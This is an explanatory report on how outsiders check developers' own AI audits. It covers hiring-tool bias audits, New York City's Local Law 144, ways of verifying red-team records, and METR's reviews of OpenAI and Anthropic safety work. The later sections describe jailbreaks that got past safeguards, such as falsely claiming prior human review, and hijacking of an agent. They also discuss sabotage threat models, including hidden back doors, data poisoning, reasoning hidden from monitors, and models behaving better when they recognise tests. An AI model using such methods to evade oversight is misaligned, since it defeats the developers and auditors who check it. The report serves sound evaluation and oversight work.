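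pymetrics gave them internal manuals, source code and the working files of seven past projects, but did not know which tests they would run. Five of the seven projects were a random sample, though pymetrics did the drawing, and only one came with its data. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university and handed over all the money before it saw the findings. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has published the contract, which allowed the team to publish its results. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

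The code calculated the ratio correctly, and the models did not use demographic data. When the auditors fed in doctored training data, as a dishonest client might, they could not produce a biased model that the code failed to flag. However, nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading a model without running the test. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues judged the design of this review reasonable, but they don't report sampling past checklists to see whether reviewers had always followed it properly.

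The auditors checked whether missing data had skewed the bias test. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value, and some groups had more gaps than others. The auditors repeated the test with several other ways of filling the gaps, and the result barely changed. The model passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, which covers the two that pymetrics checked, the 50th and the 70th. An employer that interviewed only the top tenth of applicants would be using a cut-off outside that range.

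The auditors couldn't establish whether the people in the test data resembled real applicants. pymetrics tested its models on past players who had volunteered their sex and race. It usually used more than 10,000 players and made the groups equal in size. More than 75% of players answered the survey, and the company's own study at four clients suggested that willingness to answer did not vary much between groups. pymetrics also said it rechecked live models against the people who had applied. Those rechecks would be the best safeguard, but the audit did not cover them.

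pymetrics passed. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women, and they did not investigate whether the games predict how well people do a job. Within those limits, this is a good example of outsiders checking a developer's own bias test. They read the code, tried to break the test and repeated part of it, and their conclusion matched what they had examined.

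### The HireVue audit

ORCAA's audit of HireVue, in April and May 2020, relied much more on conversation. It covered ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. These assessments score recorded interview answers and games on eight qualities, such as adaptability. ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. According to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), the auditors also tried the platform as candidates would. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that they did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly test its models.

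The interviews still turned up something that a table of impact ratios would have missed. About 5% of video answers contained too little for the model to score, so HireVue sent them to a human reviewer. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue then had the model score short answers as well, which closed the gap in how often candidates reached a human reviewer but doesn't show whether those who gave short answers were scored fairly. ORCAA also took HireVue's word that it had made its fixes.

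ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted this conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". The audit report calls the same case "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", because ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one. It also says this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) recounts that several technology publications accused the company of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue replied that it had been transparent, since anyone could get the report, but Brookings objects that readers first had to accept a nondisclosure agreement.

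The critics seem to be right about the press release, because the two documents contradict each other on whether the case was representative. Someone who read only the release would have thought the audit covered much more than it did. The audit may also have received credit for a change that was already under way. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) linked the change to the audit in its headline, but according to ORCAA's report, HireVue had begun to phase out visual analysis before the audit.

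### New York City's Local Law 144

Both companies volunteered, but New York City requires bias audits for some hiring tools. Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool in advance. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

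The law requires the auditor to take new measurements of the tool but doesn't require a check of the developer's own bias tests. It also leaves much to the auditor's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods if the summary discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the data requirements, the coverage of demographic groups and the impact ratio among the areas that need attention. Their company sells software for these audits.

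In the first large check of compliance, *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 public reports from all sources.

The number of employers that broke the law can't be determined from these numbers, because some may not have used a tool that it covers. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside the résumé can decide that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation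 that Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

Employers who published nothing also ran little risk, because the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) mostly waited for complaints, and applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes research finding that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits even when employers do publish them. Publishing also carries a legal risk, since a poor impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. The audits that did appear may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results, so it would be a mistake to treat them as typical of hiring tools.

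In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

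The Comptroller also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The results differed apparently because the Comptroller looked harder. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover the much larger number that hadn't.

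DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review bias audits more thoroughly and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violators without relying on them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the 17 possible violations. The plan would improve DCWP's review of published audits but do less about employers that don't publish them.

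Since then, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP more money and staff, and the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more data-driven investigations and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. The duties themselves had not changed by August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to assume that limited enforcement means low risk.

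### Language models that read résumés

Auditors can test a language model that scores résumés without waiting for real applicants. They give it two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name or another sign of race or sex, and compare the scores. Economists have long used this method on human recruiters. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers matched applications under distinctively white and Black names and compared how many of each got callbacks.

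*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes matched tests for the software employers use to manage job applications. It cites Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, who found in 2024 that language models screening résumés reproduced many of the gender and race disparities of older hiring algorithms.

A matched test shows whether changing a particular detail in an application changes its score, which the impact ratio can't show. In job A, an auditor could swap male and female names on all 150 applications. If no score changed, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the auditor would know that the names weren't the cause. The tool might be marking people down for career breaks, which more women have. The employer would then have to show that an unbroken career matters for the job. Matched tests also work for groups too small to give reliable rates, and they don't require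 applicants to state their race or sex. But they detect only the signals the auditor thinks to change. An internal recruiting tool at Amazon learned to penalise résumés that contained the word "women's", and an auditor who swapped only first names would have missed it.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes running such checks on individual decisions, in software that sits beside the hiring system while it is in use. Most existing toolkits compare whole groups and leave users to assemble the rest of the audit. Checking each decision would also help because an annual audit goes out of date when the developer updates the model. If the developer runs the checks, they are still an internal test, so an outsider would still need to confirm that the software checks every decision and that nobody deletes the bad results.

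A model can also look fair because it is bad at the job, which *Fairness Is Not Enough* calls the "illusion of neutrality". A model that scored résumés at random would select about the same share of every group, and swapping the names would make no difference on average. It would do well on both kinds of test, yet be useless to the employer and unfair to qualified applicants. Auditors can catch this by including résumés from clearly qualified and clearly unqualified people and checking that the model scores the qualified ones higher.

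## How can a developer's red teaming be checked?

An auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from applicants' data, but red teaming often produces no such figure. The red team reports the attacks that worked and, if it was careful, the ones that didn't. The auditor wants to know whether the reported flaws are real, whether the developer fixed them, and how many others the team probably missed. The last question is the hardest to answer because nobody has a complete list of the flaws.

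### What a red-team record should contain

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied six exercises that developers and others had made public and found no standard for what to report. It lists questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise, and these cover most of the entries in the table below. One entry, the threat model, describes the goals, skills, money and access of the attackers that the testers are imitating.

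| Entry | What the auditor asks | What a gap would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Could real attackers have more skill, money or access than the testers assumed? | Nobody can tell which attackers the result covers |
| Testers and their skills | Did the team include experts in the subject, and people who hadn't helped build the model? | A clean result may only mean that the testers didn't know how to attack |
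| Time and budget | Did the testers stop because they ran out of ideas or because they ran out of time? | A short search could pass for a thorough one |
| Model version and safeguards | Is this the version that customers get, with the same filters? | The result may describe a system that nobody uses |
| Grading | Who or what decided that an attack had worked, and how often was that decision wrong? | The success rate could be far too high or too low |
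| Findings | Did the team log failed attempts too, in enough detail for someone else to repeat them? | The auditor can't calculate a rate or confirm the flaws |
| Fixes | What did the developer change, and who decided to leave the other flaws alone? | The developer may have released the system with flaws it knew about |
| Retests | Did anyone try the attack again, and variations on it, after the change? | The fix may not work |

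Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give a clear threat model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but couldn't build one like it from scratch. Readers who think this attacker is too weak can see which assumptions to challenge. The researchers also state that they tested a near-final version of the model with similar abilities, so their figures don't exactly match those OpenAI published for the release version. An auditor would ask what changed between the two versions.

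Hours of testing are a poor measure of thoroughness. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated the hours partly by surveying the testers, and acknowledged that the testers may have overstated their time. Even an accurate total doesn't show what the testers did. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. OpenAI counted about 5,000 hours of red teaming for GPT-5, but SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers said they had got past its safeguards.

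Grading can distort the results even more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one method of attack succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method got 392 tries at each harmful request and counted as successful if the best answer was harmful, while the second got only one try. If each try has a 1% chance of working, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. An auditor therefore needs to know how many tries were made for each reported success.

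Developers often use another AI model to grade a system's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. The auditor should have experts regrade a sample of answers from each system separately, because the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem.

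The requests used to test a model may not be harmful. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in only one case. A model that answered the other nine would look much less safe than it was.

### Repeating recorded attacks

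The simplest check is to repeat some of the recorded attacks on the released version. Suppose the record lists 200 successful attacks and the developer says it has fixed them all. The auditors pick 30 at random and run them against the product that customers use. If 20 of the 200 fixes didn't work, the auditors would have only about a 3% chance of picking none of those 20.

Auditors need to run each attack several times, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. If an attack works half the time, an auditor who tries it once has a 50% chance of wrongly concluding that the developer fixed the flaw. After five tries, the chance is about 3%. For an attack that works one time in ten, the auditor would need 29 tries to get the chance below 5%.

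The auditors should also run the attacks on an archived copy of the version the red team tested. If an attack works on the old version but not on the new one, the developer probably fixed the flaw. If it works on neither, the original finding may have been a grading error, and the developer may be taking credit for fixing a flaw that never existed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes two figures that would help here, namely how often a finding recurs in independent trials and the share of false alarms that experts find in a sample.

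A developer can easily pass an exact repeat of the listed attacks by blocking their wording, so auditors should also reword the attacks, translate them or put them in code. If the original attack fails but a reworded copy works, the developer has blocked one wording without fixing the underlying flaw.

### What a clean result proves

Repeating known attacks can't reveal flaws that the red team never found. Suppose the team made 300 attempts to get instructions for a crime and all of them failed. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, so the auditor can give 1% as a 95% upper limit on the success rate. When every attempt fails, this limit is about three divided by the number of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 attempts are enough for the same limit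 and traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Ruling out rare harms takes far more attempts. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with such requirements and found that the sets were large enough for common kinds of harm, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

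A limit of 1% may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because it applies to a single attempt and most attackers can try again. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt who kept trying for an afternoon would probably succeed.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the team tried 300 rewordings of one trick, they may all have failed for the same reason, and the auditor has learned little more than from a single attempt. The same is true if the model detected signs of a test and behaved better throughout. The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried. If novices asked 300 blunt questions, the auditor wouldn't learn much about how the model responds to an expert who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces.

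Skilled testers can learn much more from a failed attack than from a harmless answer to a fixed prompt. Kaur gives an illustrative example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Testers using a fixed set of prompts to find out whether a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 answers, all harmless, for equally strong evidence of the lower rate.

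But if a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its failure is no evidence that a model is safe. A developer that reports only how often its red team succeeds hasn't shown that the team can tell the two kinds of model apart. An auditor could test this by giving the team several models, some with known weaknesses and some without, and comparing the results.

### Comparing two teams

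The auditors can also have a second team test the system and use the overlap between the two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. This method is called capture-recapture and comes from counting wild animals. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects their inspections missed, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to gaps in the logs of AI agents.

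Suppose the developer's team found 40 flaws and the outsiders found 25, of which 10 were already on the developer's list. The outsiders found 10 of the developer's 40 flaws, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all the flaws there are, their 25 must be a quarter of 100:

40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different flaws, so an estimated 45 remain unseen.

The estimate is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the system has 20 easy flaws and 180 hard ones.

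| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Developer found | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Outsiders found | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Both found | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Estimate | 20 | 180 | 100 |

The outsiders found half of the easy flaws but only a twelfth of the hard ones. The other team found most of the easy flaws, so the two lists overlap a lot, and the outsiders seem to have covered more ground than they did. The pooled estimate is 100 flaws, but the true figure is 200, and 145 remain unseen.

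If the auditors can sort the flaws by difficulty, they can estimate each kind separately, which in this example would give the right answer. But the estimate for the hard flaws depends on only two matches. One more match would lower it from 180 to 120, and one fewer would raise it to 360. The auditors also have to decide when two attacks exploit the same flaw, which is often a matter of opinion.

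The teams have to work separately on the same version. If the developer fixes the 40 flaws it found before the outsiders arrive, there will be no overlap and the formula won't give an answer. If the outsiders avoid the flaws on the developer's list, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. If they use the list to decide where to look, the estimate will probably be too low. Giving outsiders the list may still be the best way to find more flaws, so auditors may have to choose between that and an accurate estimate.

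I would treat the result as a warning more than a count. A small overlap between two independent teams' findings is a good reason to keep testing, but a large overlap is weaker evidence that the search is nearly complete, because both teams may miss the same problems.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Outsiders can also review the method before the developer relies on the results, as they did with gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads the weights of gpt-oss can train it to stop refusing, so its safety training offers little protection. Wallace and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it further on biology and on hacking exercises. The retrained model did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on most tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could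 give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. It concluded that gpt-oss was below High too.

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine this method: the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, and they could question OpenAI's researchers. METR (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted only recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

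METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six of them highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. This test mattered because o3 had already outscored the experts on the other three biology tests. METR asked for more checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors, so that a low score was less likely to reflect a lack of practice. At METR's request, OpenAI reported refusals separately from failed attempts.

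By OpenAI's count, it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the total from all three reviewers at 22, of which it acted on 11, and explains why it declined three that reviewers had called highly urgent:

- One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
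- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test provided the same information.
- The third was to count closed models' refusals as failures when comparing them with gpt-oss. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

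METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI's model card lists this recommendation as adopted, but METR considers it only partly addressed because OpenAI did not publish which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. So although METR could help make the tests harder to pass, it couldn't confirm that the results justified the conclusion.

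METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that, at OpenAI's request, it removed one passage about differences between the draft and the published paper, and that its conclusions stayed the same. Those differences would have helped an auditor see what the review changed.

### Flaws that government testers found before release

Government testers have run their own attacks on several frontier models, which indirectly checks the developers' red teaming. If the testers find serious flaws in a system the developer's team has already tested, that team probably missed something.

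In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again, submitting more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the flaws they found let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to stop this. The work continued through the two releases in July and August, and OpenAI doesn't specify how many fixes it made before the releases.

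AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested the filters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack that got past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, a flaw Anthropic then patched. Another attack disguised whole conversations in a way the filters couldn't detect, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards against that entire class of attack. The testers found some flaws before deployment and others afterwards, but Anthropic doesn't say when each was found.

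The timing is clearer for GPT-5.6, released in 2026. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before the release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

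The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. An auditor would have to record the vulnerability as reported and addressed, but not as fixed.

CAISI's best-known finding came after the release of ChatGPT Agent, when it discovered two weaknesses that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers thought the weaknesses were useless to attackers until they combined them with a method of hijacking the AI itself. This attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. A team that knew only conventional security or only language models might have missed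 the combined attack.

These accounts come mostly from the companies, which have an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the testing led to concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The companies don't report how many of the flaws their own testers had already found, so outsiders can't use the overlap to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

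The testers also had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models without some of the guardrails, let it read the reasoning of the AI that monitors conversations, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This made the search faster, but an attack that worked in the test might therefore be much harder for a member of the public to develop.

The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Auditors can therefore learn more from how much work an attack took than from whether it succeeded. For some kinds of request, the effort the institute's experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. METR reports that in 2026, outsiders tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents internally and found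 flaws that the companies had missed.

### Is red teaming just for show?

Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. A developer can choose the testers, the time limit and the definition of success, and still truthfully say it has red-teamed its model. Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises. The organisers of only three published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and the organisers of only one published their full set of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who run such tests at Microsoft, acknowledge that many questions about how to conduct red teaming remain open.

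The objection applies most strongly to success rates and to tests that found no flaws. A working attack is useful even without a standard, because the developer can repeat it and fix the flaw. The fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic support this. Chouldechova and colleagues don't extend their criticism to exercises that only look for examples of failures, and Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private.

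Kaur argues that even clean results are useful evidence if the harm is common enough. Suppose testers want to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of prompts. A run of 520 independent prompts with no harmful answers would be stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single harmful answer would be for the higher one. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the same clean run would provide almost no evidence. A developer can do this calculation before testing and limit its claims accordingly.

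Without an outside standard, an auditor may have only the developer's own test plan to check the red team against. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the ones the company picked. METR had much less freedom with gpt-oss, since OpenAI limited the scope of METR's advice and kept the thresholds to itself.

A standard that prescribed a fixed list of attacks could make red teaming worse, because developers would train their models to resist those attacks and testers would have less reason to look for new ones. A standard for reporting would avoid this by requiring developers to disclose the threat model, the number of attempts, the grading errors and the flaws they left unfixed, while leaving testers free to choose their attacks.

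## How can a developer's impact assessment or risk report be checked?

An auditor can repeat a recorded attack to see whether it still works. An impact assessment or risk report gives the auditor less to repeat, because it is mostly an argument about how much harm a system could do. Outsiders can review that argument by checking whether the developer's evidence and reasoning support its conclusion, or they can do their own assessment, with different questions and evidence, and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

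Suppose the tool that flags families for child-protection staff flags 500 families a year, 300 of them wrongly. The developer rates the harm from false alarms as low because caseworkers review every flag before anything happens, and in a trial they cleared 95% of the wrongly flagged families. At that rate, only 15 families a year would be wrongly investigated. The rating depends almost entirely on the 95% figure, so a reviewer would ask where it came from. If caseworkers had an hour per family in the trial but have ten minutes in their normal work, they may clear far fewer. If they cleared 70%, 90 families a year would be wrongly investigated.

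To find this out, the reviewer needs the trial records and a few conversations with staff. But a reviewer who works through the developer's list of harms may miss a harm that isn't on it. Someone who began by talking to families might learn that parents with addictions had stopped seeking treatment because they'd heard that the tool uses health records. An independent assessment is better at finding such omissions because it doesn't depend on the developer's assumptions. However, it is much more expensive and may miss the developer's own errors. A team that measured false alarms from scratch would have no reason to open the trial records, so the developer could go on running poor trials.

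METR, the nonprofit that reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In May 2026 it also published its own assessment of four developers.

### The first review, October 2025

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, which it defined as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model hiding back doors in code for later models to use, or poisoning those models' training data. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while working on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals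 that stayed the same across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether Anthropic had presented enough evidence for each claim, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR graded each problem by whether it could change the overall conclusion, much as a financial auditor judges whether an error is material. Anthropic had treated the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR responded that ease of jailbreaking has barely any bearing on that ability, but classed the problem as minor. METR also gave little weight to experiments in which auditors had detected bad traits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those traits appeared so often and were so easy to trigger that detecting them showed little about whether Anthropic would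 catch rarer or subtler ones.

Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, a review by its own stress-testing team, and samples of test data. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's own conclusion would depend on, and asked whether the company could confirm each one. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to see whether theirs would match. By publication it had interviewed only one, who gave a broadly consistent account.

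The most useful finding came from METR's follow-up on a checklist answer. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave such intentions out. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

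METR's main disagreement was on the same subject. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be pursuing bad goals almost by instinct, without ever writing them down, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. But it thought this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities, and agreed that the sabotage risk was low.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. More than half of the original issues were gone, many because Anthropic had revised its report. This is good evidence that a review can improve a risk report, but weaker evidence that it makes the models safer. METR did welcome steps that Anthropic had suggested to reduce the pressure on future models' reasoning.

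METR had to rely on some information it couldn't verify, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates mattered for judging how much more capable Opus 4 could be. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement but made no changes. METR also examined the redactions Anthropic made to its own report and found them small, properly marked and justified.

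### The second review, March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report, in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw an unredacted version along with other materials, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests of whether the model behaves as intended, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests and behaved better than usual. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

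METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably consider that evidence, but a developer can't use it to justify releasing a model, because it doesn't exist until after the release.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed it separately. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report similarly, but it recommends that readers use its review of the original. This is sensible for readers who want to judge Anthropic's internal work, because the revised version also reflects the reviewers' work.

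### The staff survey, May 2026

METR's third review, its most critical, covered a section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The worry is that a model could take over the work of human researchers and greatly speed up the creation of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any domain.

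Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing of the questions was a problem. METR's earlier research had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic's summary also counted one person's missing answer as a negative response.

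One missing answer can matter more here than in an ordinary opinion poll because Anthropic's claim was about research in *any* domain, so a single well-informed "yes" could refute it. Suppose a company has ten research areas and asks two people from each whether the model could take over their work. In one area it could, and each of the two people there has a 50% chance of realising this. There is a 25% chance that neither does and the survey gets no positive answers. If one of the two leaves the question blank and the company counts that as a "no", the chance rises to 50%.

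Coarse answer options can hide how much a model speeds up research. If the question is whether a model could replace a researcher, and the only options are yes and no, someone who works twice as fast because of the model will still answer no. METR also objected that Anthropic's overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

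METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. Based only on that evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed because, since the release of Opus 4.6, its own evaluations had indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research and development in any of them.

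If METR could only have passed or failed the report, it would have had to either endorse a poor survey or suggest that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. For anyone who wants to know how good a developer's internal assurance is, METR's judgement on the evidence matters more than its agreement with the conclusion. That agreement came largely from evidence gathered elsewhere, so it shouldn't count in the survey's favour.

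METR recommended a larger sample, different framing, finer answer options and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic planned to revise the section, and METR updated its review to cover the expected changes. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concludes that the evidence is inadequate. For this review too, METR had seen non-public materials, including some from an earlier review.

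### A review on paper, October 2026

Anthropic published its 186-page second Risk Report in August 2026. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for readers in computer security. It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters that it hadn't noticed earlier. A reviewer who had only read a description of those filters would have been unlikely to find the gap. To find it, someone would have had to test the filters or check what they had been applied to.

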